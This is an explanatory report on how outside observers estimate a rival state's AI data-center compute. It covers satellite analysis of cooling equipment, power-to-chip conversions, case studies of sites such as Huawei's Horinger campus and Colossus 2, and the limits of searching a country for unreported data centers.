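# Monitoring a rival's AI compute without its cooperation

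## What outside observers are trying to measure

Companies and governments train and run advanced AI models on specialized chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centers. The computing capacity of these chips, or compute, limits how large a model a country can train and how many copies it can run at once. A government worried about a rival's AI program therefore wants to know how much compute the rival has and how the rival uses it.

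Under an agreement, the rival could declare its data centers and admit inspectors to check the declaration, but this lasts only while the rival consents. The declaration would include addresses and power connections, which an attacker could use to choose targets. If hackers or missiles damage one of the rival's AI sites, or if it expects such an attack, its government has an obvious reason to stop declaring and send the inspectors home. The US think tank Brookings, in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Once access ends, other states have to rely on satellite images, heat and electricity readings, trade records, intercepted communications and human sources.

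Every state is already in that position, because no international body inspects AI data centers today. The full UN membership held its first dedicated meeting on AI governance only in July 2026, according to the European Union's statement to the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). President Trump rejected international oversight of AI outright that week (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The United States and China did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety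 channel* (Wu, 2026) does not mention inspections among the terms.

Current monitoring of American and Chinese compute is a reasonable guide to what outside methods can do. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, which it builds from satellite images, permits and company statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a similar effort. These projects overstate the power of outside methods in one respect, since American companies file permits and advertise their sites, and a hostile state would do neither. But the groups also work without spies or intercepts, so their results understate what those methods can do. Even the US government lacks good figures for its own territory. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration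 did not propose surveying every data center of 1 megawatt (MW) or more until November 27, 2026. The survey would replace estimates of their electricity use with site-level data.

### National technical means

In arms control, a state's own remote methods of checking on another are called national technical means. The classic examples are photographic satellites and signals interception. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly authorized such means and forbade the parties to interfere with them. A rival that has signed no such agreement has not promised to leave monitoring undisturbed.

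*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any method that needs little or no access to the suspected country. It lists remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It separates these from inspections, which need the country's approval, and from chips that report their own location or use, which need rules for hardware makers. An informant is hardly a technical means in the older sense, but the broader list suits AI because evidence of chips comes from trade records and employees as well as from physical sites.

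Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge that a state may be able to carry out intelligence work alone, but they call its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties will have trouble checking the results. A government can therefore be right about a hidden site and still fail to convince anyone else. They treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

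### Four separate questions

"How much AI compute does the rival have?" combines several questions, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

Observers try to estimate how many chips the state has from factory output, sales figures and smuggling cases. These sources give a national total but don't show where the chips are.

Satellite images, building permits and power lines help observers locate chips, but observers may be able to count many more chips than they can locate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but had identified facilities holding only 15 percent of the chips. Coverage has since improved. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with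 a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

Observers want to know whether the chips are running, since a finished building may not have its hardware yet and a fully equipped one may be partly idle. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption at large AI data centers is 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Heat and electricity readings are the obvious evidence to use.

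Observers want to know who uses the chips and for what. Ownership is a poor guide to who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) observes that many systems are open to remote customers through cloud services, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. Oracle owns the large site at Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Outsiders know this because the companies announced it, but Epoch AI notes that a data center's tenants are often secret. The purpose is even harder to determine, because the same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' queries the next without any change to the outside of the building.

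To analysts, detection means finding a site, attribution means learning who controls and uses it, and characterization means learning what it runs. Analysts may detect a site within days of a new satellite image, but the image may reveal almost nothing about what the site runs. Intercepts and human sources are more likely to provide that information.

### What inspectors on site can add

Inspectors inside a data center can count the chips, identify their type and see how the operator has connected them, but even that does not reveal what the chips compute. Wasil and colleagues think inspections will probably catch a forbidden training run only if the chips keep some log of their activity.

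Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could go further. The operator first declares which models it trained, with what code and data. Network taps intercept data passing between chips, and sensors measure things like power use. Inspectors then rerun parts of the declared work on a separate, trusted cluster and check that the results match. They also add up the computing that all declared jobs should have required and compare the sum with the total implied by the sensors. If the sum falls short, that suggests undeclared work. Inspectors can also interview staff. Many of the devices in this scheme do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Still, a distant observer could not do this accounting at all, because even a perfect measurement of a site's electricity would give only a total, with no list of jobs to compare it with.

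Inspectors visit the sites a state declares, so they cannot count hidden compute, meaning AI chips whose existence, location or use outsiders do not know. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if nobody can find hidden facilities, a control regime covers only the compute that states choose to disclose. Some outside monitoring is therefore needed even when a rival cooperates.

### Units and scale

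Chips differ widely in speed, so a raw count means little. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI calculates it from the peak rate at which chips perform 8-bit arithmetic, the format that it believes most frontier training runs use:

H100e = (number of chips × operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

A site's computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e) is the combined speed of its chips divided by the speed of one H100. A site with 50,000 chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, has 125,000 H100e. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two sites with the same H100e may not be equally good at training a large model.

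Outside observers seldom see chips. They see cooling equipment and power lines, so they have to estimate compute from electricity. IT power is what the servers, storage and network switches draw. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Facility power divided by IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak-load PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

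Published figures for power per chip disagree mainly because they stop at different points in this chain. Nvidia rates the H100 chip itself at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies by 1.82 for the rest of the server and the network, which gives about 1.3 kilowatts (kW) of IT power. Cooling and losses bring facility power to between 1.5 and 1.8 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 1 kW. Newer chips also complicate the comparison because they do more work per watt, so an H100e of compute on recent hardware can need less electricity than an actual H100.

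The table below uses a range of 1 to 1.5 kW of facility power per H100e, which fits the largest sites of late 2026. The comparisons use the rule in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, serves about a million American homes, so one H100e needs roughly as much electricity as one home. The descriptions of smaller sites come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

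| Compute (H100e) | Facility power | Familiar comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | 100 to 150 homes; the equipment fits in a 12-meter container |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 1,000 to 1,500 homes; cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | A small town; a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Two to three times a small city such as Albany, New York |
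| 1 million | 1,000–1,500 MW | A mid-sized city such as San Diego, or somewhat more |

The leading American sites have reached the bottom row. These are Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026, with the power per unit of compute worked out from them:

| Site | IT power | Compute | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 1.27 kW |
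| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 0.85 kW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 0.81 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 0.83 kW |

New Carlisle draws the most power but ranks third in compute. On these ratios, an observer who measured 1,000 MW of IT power at an unfamiliar site, without knowing anything about its chips, could estimate its compute at anywhere from about 790,000 to 1.2 million H100e. Any error in the power estimate would widen that range.

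The 96 sites in the database have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about two thirds of it for computing hardware, so the largest projects leave evidence in trade and finance as well as on the landscape.

### Why deterrence and treaties need the answer

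One group that needs to know about a rival's AI compute hopes to prevent any state from using AI to dominate the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will sabotage a rival's AI project if they think it threatens their survival, and that the expectation of sabotage will discourage such projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff. Its ladder of escalation begins with espionage, because an attacker has to know what to target, and then moves to covert tampering with a training run, open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and, in the extreme case, missiles.

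The threat of sabotage works only if the rival believes that others can find its compute. Hendrycks and colleagues write that undeclared data centers "can be easily detected via satellite imagery", which is plausible for the sites in the table above but much less so for small ones. They also want states to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data center that only serves consumers, and they propose inspections so that no state has to decide on an attack based on espionage alone. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand these inspections, but it could equally lead the threatened state to refuse them. The would-be attacker would then lack the evidence that was meant to keep it from attacking the wrong building.

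Supporters of treaties need the same facts for a different reason. A government that limits its own AI development may fall behind a rival that continues in secret. Baker and colleagues argue that states may therefore refuse limits unless they can check that others keep them. Wasil and colleagues ask for reliable warning before a cheater gains a meaningful lead.

How hard it is to monitor compute from outside depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would prohibit training runs above a ceiling of between 10^24 and 10^27 arithmetic operations, depending on the proposal. An H100 averaging 40 percent of its peak speed for 100 days would perform about 7 × 10^21 operations (1.979 × 10^15 per second × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds). At that rate, a 100-day run at the highest ceiling would occupy about 146,000 H100s, which need as much electricity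 as a city, while a run at the lowest would occupy about 146, enough to fill one or two containers. The proposal with the lowest ceiling would also require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s.

Deterrence can tolerate gaps in monitoring that would ruin a strict treaty. A state that wants to deter a bid for dominance has to find a few very large projects and identify them correctly, because a mistake could lead it to attack an ordinary business. A treaty partner has to be confident that no forbidden capacity exists anywhere in the country, down to the smallest size that would allow a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that size to shrink because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model.

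## Estimating a known site's capacity from satellite images

Satellite images can show a data center's cooling equipment, though not the chips inside. Nearly all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat, and a large AI data center produces so much that its cooling equipment usually stands outside, on the roof or around the building. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his group concentrates on cooling because it is such a useful clue to power consumption.

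Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the fullest public account of the method. An analyst estimates how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, uses that to estimate how much electricity the computers can draw, and then estimates how many chips that electricity could power. Each conversion adds some error.

### Locating the buildings and dating their construction

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases (a later section covers finding unreported sites). These sources often give only a city or county, so analysts have to find the buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

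Analysts can tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by the equipment around it. The cooling units look like boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the building and have no fans. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot full of metal equipment, but in China a plain rectangular building often covers it. Analysts need images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less to recognize these features, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and even smaller pixels to make out the small fans on some cooling units. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

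Analysts then compare images from different dates. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with 10-meter pixels, which are too coarse to show a fan but good enough to show when builders clear land or finish a roof. Sharper commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Images from the middle of construction can be especially useful because, before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how the rows of server racks will run.

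Analysts can also use a series of dated images to correct the owner's timeline. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW data center that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images supported Khazna's October 2024 announcement that work had begun. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and in August the steel frame was still nearing completion. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

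### From fans to megawatts

The analyst next has to identify the type of cooling equipment in the image. An evaporative cooling tower, which removes heat by evaporating water, has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller, which blows air over coils of refrigerant, has many small fans. The chillers at Stargate Abilene have 24 each.

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted regressions to them, with separate models for chillers and towers. The inputs are features that an analyst can measure from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. The output is the heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

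IT power = (heat removed per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling equipment removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the IT hardware, so the estimate has to include a cooling overhead. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power, and the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using its model, Epoch AI estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry usually converts 3 gallons per minute to 4,396 watts of heat, so the listed capacity is equivalent to 211.7 MW, within 1 percent of the estimate. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, which would put the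 building's IT power between about 175 and 210 MW.

Few checks have turned out as well as this one, and the estimate depends heavily on identifying the equipment correctly. Each cooling tower fan at Omaha accounts for about 15 MW. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, Epoch AI calculated that 121 air-cooled chillers could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each, so one Omaha fan removes as much heat as about nine of those chillers. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. That mistake was noticeable because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error that produced a plausible figure would be harder to detect.

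Even when the analyst identifies the type of cooling unit correctly, the same unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be as much as twice the model's figure or as little as half. Errors have been smaller in practice. Epoch AI obtained the actual cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates nearly matched both. In other cases, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a range of 71 to 140 MW.

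These tests probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. Epoch AI used the same reference data to adjust the model after the first version produced larger errors. Also, only well-documented sites have reference values.

The model can't estimate a building's capacity if satellite images show no cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as AI servers use more power in the same space. Water-cooled chillers are also hard to count because operators usually keep them indoors.

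### From megawatts to chips

With an estimate of IT power, the number of chips follows from a division:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers other computing equipment in the building. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI replaces both overheads with a single factor of 1.74.

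The formula requires a chip type, which satellite images cannot show. If the owner has not disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying, assuming that chips are installed one quarter after they are sold. For example, it would assume that a Google building that opened in early 2026 holds a mix of two generations of Google's TPU chips, and that a Microsoft building from mid-2025 holds Nvidia's B200.

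The table shows how much this choice matters for a building with 100 MW of IT power. The H100 row uses the formula with a 700-watt chip and a server overhead of 1.82. The B200 row uses the figures for the first cluster at Colossus 2, and the Huawei row uses the estimate for the Horinger campus, both given below.

| Chips in the building | Number of chips | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, in GB200 servers | 46,000 | 116,000 H100e |
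| Nvidia H100 | 69,000 | 69,000 H100e |
| Huawei Ascend, mostly 910C | 66,000 | 48,000 H100e |

An analyst who mistook Huawei chips for B200s would overstate the site's compute by a factor of 2.4, while most errors in the power estimate are within a factor of 1.4. Identifying the chip type is therefore the weakest step in the method when the site's owner is unknown.

Purchase dates do not always show which chips a site contains, because owners can mix old and new hardware. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* page lists three types of Nvidia chip at SpaceXAI's older Memphis site. Using ownership data also risks circular reasoning. Epoch AI studies the data centers of xAI, SpaceXAI's former name, to estimate which chips the company owned, so it cannot use that estimate to work out what those data centers contain. It says it relies only on the independent part of its ownership data.

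### Signs that a building is running

Analysts look for signs of activity to judge whether a finished building is in use. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so the blades of a turning fan appear in a slightly different place in each color. This leaves colored smears, or "ghosts", in the combined image. Warm, moist air may condense into a visible plume above evaporative cooling towers. Parked cars suggest that people are working inside.

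Turning fans are the most useful of these three signs, provided that many are turning. A plume is the next most useful because it suggests that a tower is working, but its absence proves little, since plumes depend on the weather and dry coolers never produce them. Cars are the least useful. They show only that staff are probably on site, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, and they may belong to construction workers.

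The image on Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* page shows colored artifacts on many fans and cars at the entrances, so Epoch AI treats both buildings as operational and counts 133 MW of IT power and 151,000 H100e. The image on its *Meta Huntsville* page shows artifacts on only a few fans on one building, and construction equipment is still on the site, so Epoch AI counts Huntsville as 0 MW. Some servers there may already have been running, or the operator may have been testing the cooling.

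These signs do not show how hard the chips are working, because an image cannot capture fan speed. The cooling method can therefore estimate a site's capacity but not how much electricity it actually uses. Infrared images and grid data, which a later section covers, give more direct evidence of use.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is a good test of the method outside the United States because it had to rely mainly on images.

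The campus has three zones, West, South and North, and land clearing began in all three in October 2023. The zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings with very different amounts of cooling equipment on their roofs, a difference that an estimate from floor area would have missed. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone had no visible cooling equipment, and another had three cooling towers and several small chillers. Buildings in the South zone had many more of both.

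The cooling units had not changed for at least six months, so installers were probably not partway through the job. A server rack in an ordinary cloud data center draws about 15 to 20 kW, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*, and Cottier and Bye note that modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. They concluded that the North zone probably does not house powerful AI chips, and left it out.

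That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. The cooling model gave them a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page lists 216 MW because Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district, the Horinger New Area. Three of the four buildings appear to be running, and they account for 170 MW.

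The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for each building after this reduction, including one that Huawei is still constructing.

| Building | Zone | In operation | IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | By June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | South | By May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | South | By August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | West | Expected December 2026 | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |
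| 6 | South | Expected February 2028 | 135 MW | 37,000 H100e |

The dates come from the signs described above. Building 1 had colored artifacts on its fans in June 2025 and vapor over its towers in March 2026. Building 4 had new cooling towers in the March image but no vapor, and a crane stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. Building 2 looked complete in June 2026 but has shown no sign of operation. The local government announced a completion filing for it around September 23, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

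To estimate which chips were installed, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time and assumed a four-month delay between sale and installation. They inferred that the first building has a mix of Ascend 910C chips and older 910B chips, and that the others have only 910Cs. They estimate that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are in operation. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs at about 0.76 H100e, which gives an estimate of about 81,000 H100e for the campus, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye consider this plausible partly because it would require only 11 percent of the 910Cs Huawei had sold.

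Horinger has 18 percent of the IT power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, but only about 7 percent of its compute, because its chips are less efficient. Horinger needs about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100 equivalent, compared with 0.85 kW at Colossus 2.

If the 170 MW at Horinger supplied B200s, the campus would have almost 200,000 H100e, well above the top of the confidence interval, so the interval is valid only if the buildings contain Huawei's chips. There are good reasons to think they do, since Huawei runs the campus and its documentation describes "hypernode" servers designed mainly for training and running large models. But an analyst with only the images would not have known this.

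The occupancy rate is another weak point because it describes the whole New Area and may not fit Huawei's AI buildings. If every rack in the three running buildings were in use, the estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e.

These errors are too small to close the gap with Colossus 2. Horinger would have 13 percent of Colossus 2's compute at the top of the confidence interval, and 18 percent if the campus were full of B200s. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, less than 8 percent of its projection for Colossus 2 a year earlier. Horinger's rank within China is less certain. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data center hubs and found two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed it, and differences of that size are well within the margin of error.

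### How permits and company statements check the images

Colossus 2 is easier to check, because SpaceX published figures for it while preparing to go public. Before that, analysts had only satellite images and what Elon Musk, who runs the company, had posted. SemiAnalysis' *xAI’s Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reports 119 air-cooled chillers by August 22, 2025, with about 200 MW of cooling capacity, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from September 8.

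SpaceX's filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with about 210 MW of "compute power". On its *Colossus 2* page, Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone, which corresponds to 239 MW of IT power. By the same reading of the filing, the site had grown to 946 MW by June 2026. Images of the cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW and images of the gas turbines about 900 MW, so these estimates were 10 and 5 percent too low. The power estimates were good, but they provide little evidence about whether chips can be identified from above, because Musk's posts had already pointed to the GB200.

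Images can also show that a company's statement is false. In January 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt training cluster, but satellite images suggested that the site had only 350 MW of cooling, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* in Tom's Hardware. Forecasts from images are less reliable than estimates of what already exists. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of facility power by February 2026. The site had only 490 MW of IT power in early April, and its facility power passed 1 GW between then and mid-June.

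American companies must file permits with local authorities, and these often contain details that satellite images can't show. Data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The permit lists the number and capacity of the generators, and applications may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Operators have often bought enough backup power for the site's peak load, so the generators' total capacity provides a second estimate of the site's size. This estimate is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites now have backup power for much less than their peak load.

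For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI used six sources on facility power, some of them direct reports and others its own cooling and chip models. They gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The highest figure is about 1.4 times the lowest, even though the site is well documented. For Colossus 1, an earlier estimate from cooling equipment alone ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW.

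The local utility in Memphis had published the capacity of two substations at Colossus 1, one of them 150 MW. Satellite images showed a third that looked about as large as that one, and the utility later confirmed plans to supply another 150 MW.

Permits can also be inaccurate, because they describe what a company intends or is allowed to do. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs taken in the spring of 2025 showed 35. At the plant that powers Colossus 2, Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted about 59 turbines in satellite images in May 2026, totaling about 1.3 GW. The state had issued a permit in March for 41 permanent generators totaling 1.2 GW, but the company had not yet installed any of them, so the permitted capacity was close to Cleanview's total even though the machines were different.

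Published chip counts can also be misread. A GB200 combines two B200 chips, but Epoch AI has found that when industry sources count "GB200s" they usually mean single B200s. An analyst who takes the term literally would estimate twice the actual compute.

### Estimates without documents

China publishes less of this material. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers does not file the annual report that US regulators require of listed companies, and that several of the largest landlords have never sold shares to the public. Published estimates of the country's total data center capacity, for AI and everything else, differ by a factor of 15. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi counted more than 1,000 facilities, with a combined capacity of over 24 GW.

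The compute estimate for VNET's campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, depends heavily on which chips are installed there. VNET has described the campus as oriented toward large language models. Epoch AI estimates on its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* page that the site has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e, based on images, the cooling model and assumptions about which chips were available. It says the chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and assumes they are Ascend 910Cs. If they were B200s, the same power would support about 257,000 H100e. Depending on the chip type, the campus could therefore have one and a half times or three times as much compute as Horinger.

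The estimate for Horinger would be much weaker if Huawei and the local authorities had published nothing. An analyst could still identify the three running buildings and put their capacity at about 225 MW, but wouldn't know the occupancy rate and so couldn't adjust that figure down. That capacity would be equivalent to 107,000 H100e if the chips were Ascend 910Cs, or 262,000 if they were B200s. If the power estimate could also be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the range would widen to between about 77,000 and 370,000, nearly a fivefold difference. The true figure could be even lower if the racks were half empty.

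Such a range would still be useful to a government that fears a single enormous project, because even its upper end is far below Colossus 2's capacity. It would be much less useful for checking a treaty that capped a country's total compute, especially if the analyst made the same mistake about chip type at every site. The estimates would then all be wrong in the same direction, so the errors would not average out across sites.

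### Chinese images of American sites

Analysts outside the United States can use these methods too. In June 2026 Changguang Satellite, a Chinese company under US sanctions for allegedly helping Iran, published detailed images of Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California, and Apple's in Cupertino. *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a company spokesman who called the release "routine satellite news" and said that images from the company's Jilin-1 satellites were publicly available.

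Satellites that can photograph office buildings in Santa Clara can also photograph the data centers in Memphis and Abilene, which, unlike the offices, offer evidence about compute. A Chinese analyst could estimate the compute there more easily than Cottier and Bye could at Horinger, because American permits, utility announcements and stock-market filings are public, and Epoch AI publishes estimates and annotated images of the sites.

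## Searching a country for unreported data centers

Every estimate in the previous section relied on knowing where the data center was. Analysts could count the chillers at Colossus 2 because they knew which building in Memphis to look at. An observer searching for a rival's unreported data centers must consider every building large enough to be one and correctly reject nearly all of them.

Mistakes in a search also do more harm than mistakes in assessing a known site. Misjudging a known site's cooling throws the estimate off, usually by a factor of less than 1.4, but missing a site leaves all of its capacity out of the total, and nothing in the results shows the omission.

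Researchers differ on how promising such a search is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates satellite detection of new data centers as highly feasible within a year, but adds that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that even the largest data centers may look too generic for an analyst to find without already knowing where they are. A substation beside a large building may supply a neighboring building instead. Cooling units vary between companies and countries, so an analyst who learned from American sites may not recognize a foreign data center.

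The search is also harder because data centers are difficult to identify until late in construction. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced its data center in Ajman, an image of the site showed two fenced construction yards and some temporary white storage units, but nothing that pointed to a data center. The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages, and the clearest signs of a data center, its cooling equipment and substations, arrive in the seventh. Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 MW data centers in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues. An annual survey could therefore show bare ground one year and a working data center the next, so an observer who wants early warning has to repeat the search every few months.

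### Clymer's image classifier

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to detect data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find on his results. The program detected every data center in his sample with a capacity above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). The smallest was a university's computing cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centers, although in a search these errors matter as much as the misses.

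These results show that a program can recognize large data centers from above, but they give little indication of how often it would fail across a whole country. If a classifier catches all *n* sites in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95 percent confidence level, or almost 10 percent for a test of 30 sites. The four failures are even weaker evidence, because a program that caught half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

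The 10 MW threshold is also approximate. None of the four missed sites had a capacity between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the sample does not show where in that range the classifier begins to fail.

Any such test is also biased, even with a larger sample, because it can include only data centers that somebody has already found, and these are probably easier to recognize than the rest. Clymer's sites were also undisguised (a later section covers deliberate concealment). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. They also note that it is not a lower limit on the size of site that can be detected, since more effort might reveal smaller sites and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in the public research.

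### Why small sites look ordinary

There are physical reasons to expect a threshold somewhere near 10 MW. As a data center shrinks, its cooling equipment becomes more like the equipment on other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes of data center with US government statistics on commercial buildings:

| Size of site | Typical cooling equipment | How common similar equipment is on US commercial buildings |
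|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e, about 10 MW | Array of cooling towers, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers: 43 percent of buildings above 18,500 square meters, 3 percent of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100e, about 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Central chillers: 3 percent of buildings, with 19 percent of all floor space |
| 100 H100e, about 0.1 MW | Outdoor condensers beside a container | Packaged air conditioners: 43 percent of buildings, with 58 percent of all floor space |

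A site with 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs as much cooling equipment as a building many times larger usually has. Such large cooling plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider an array of cooling towers beside such a small building an anomaly that an analyst could notice.

At 1,000 H100e, a site no longer stands out, because its chillers are long boxes like those used by hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices. A site with 100 H100e has two to six small cooling units, whose condensers look like those of a shop or restaurant.

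The argument is weakest at the top of the table, because it depends on a 10 MW site using cooling towers. Some of the largest AI data centers use air-cooled chillers instead. Those at Colossus 2 remove about 1.65 MW of heat each, so six could cool a 10 MW site. Six large chillers beside a building of 2,000 square meters would still be unusual, but less so than an array of towers. Small buildings with towers are also numerous, since 3 percent of a million buildings is 30,000. An analyst therefore has to notice that a data center's towers are unusually large and stand on the ground, whereas most commercial buildings with towers have smaller ones on the roof.

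Drones and aircraft can photograph a building from the side and resolve details of a few centimeters, but these sharper images would be of limited help because a chiller that cools servers looks the same from any angle as one that cools hospital wards. A hostile state can also close its airspace to drones and aircraft, though it cannot close it to satellites.

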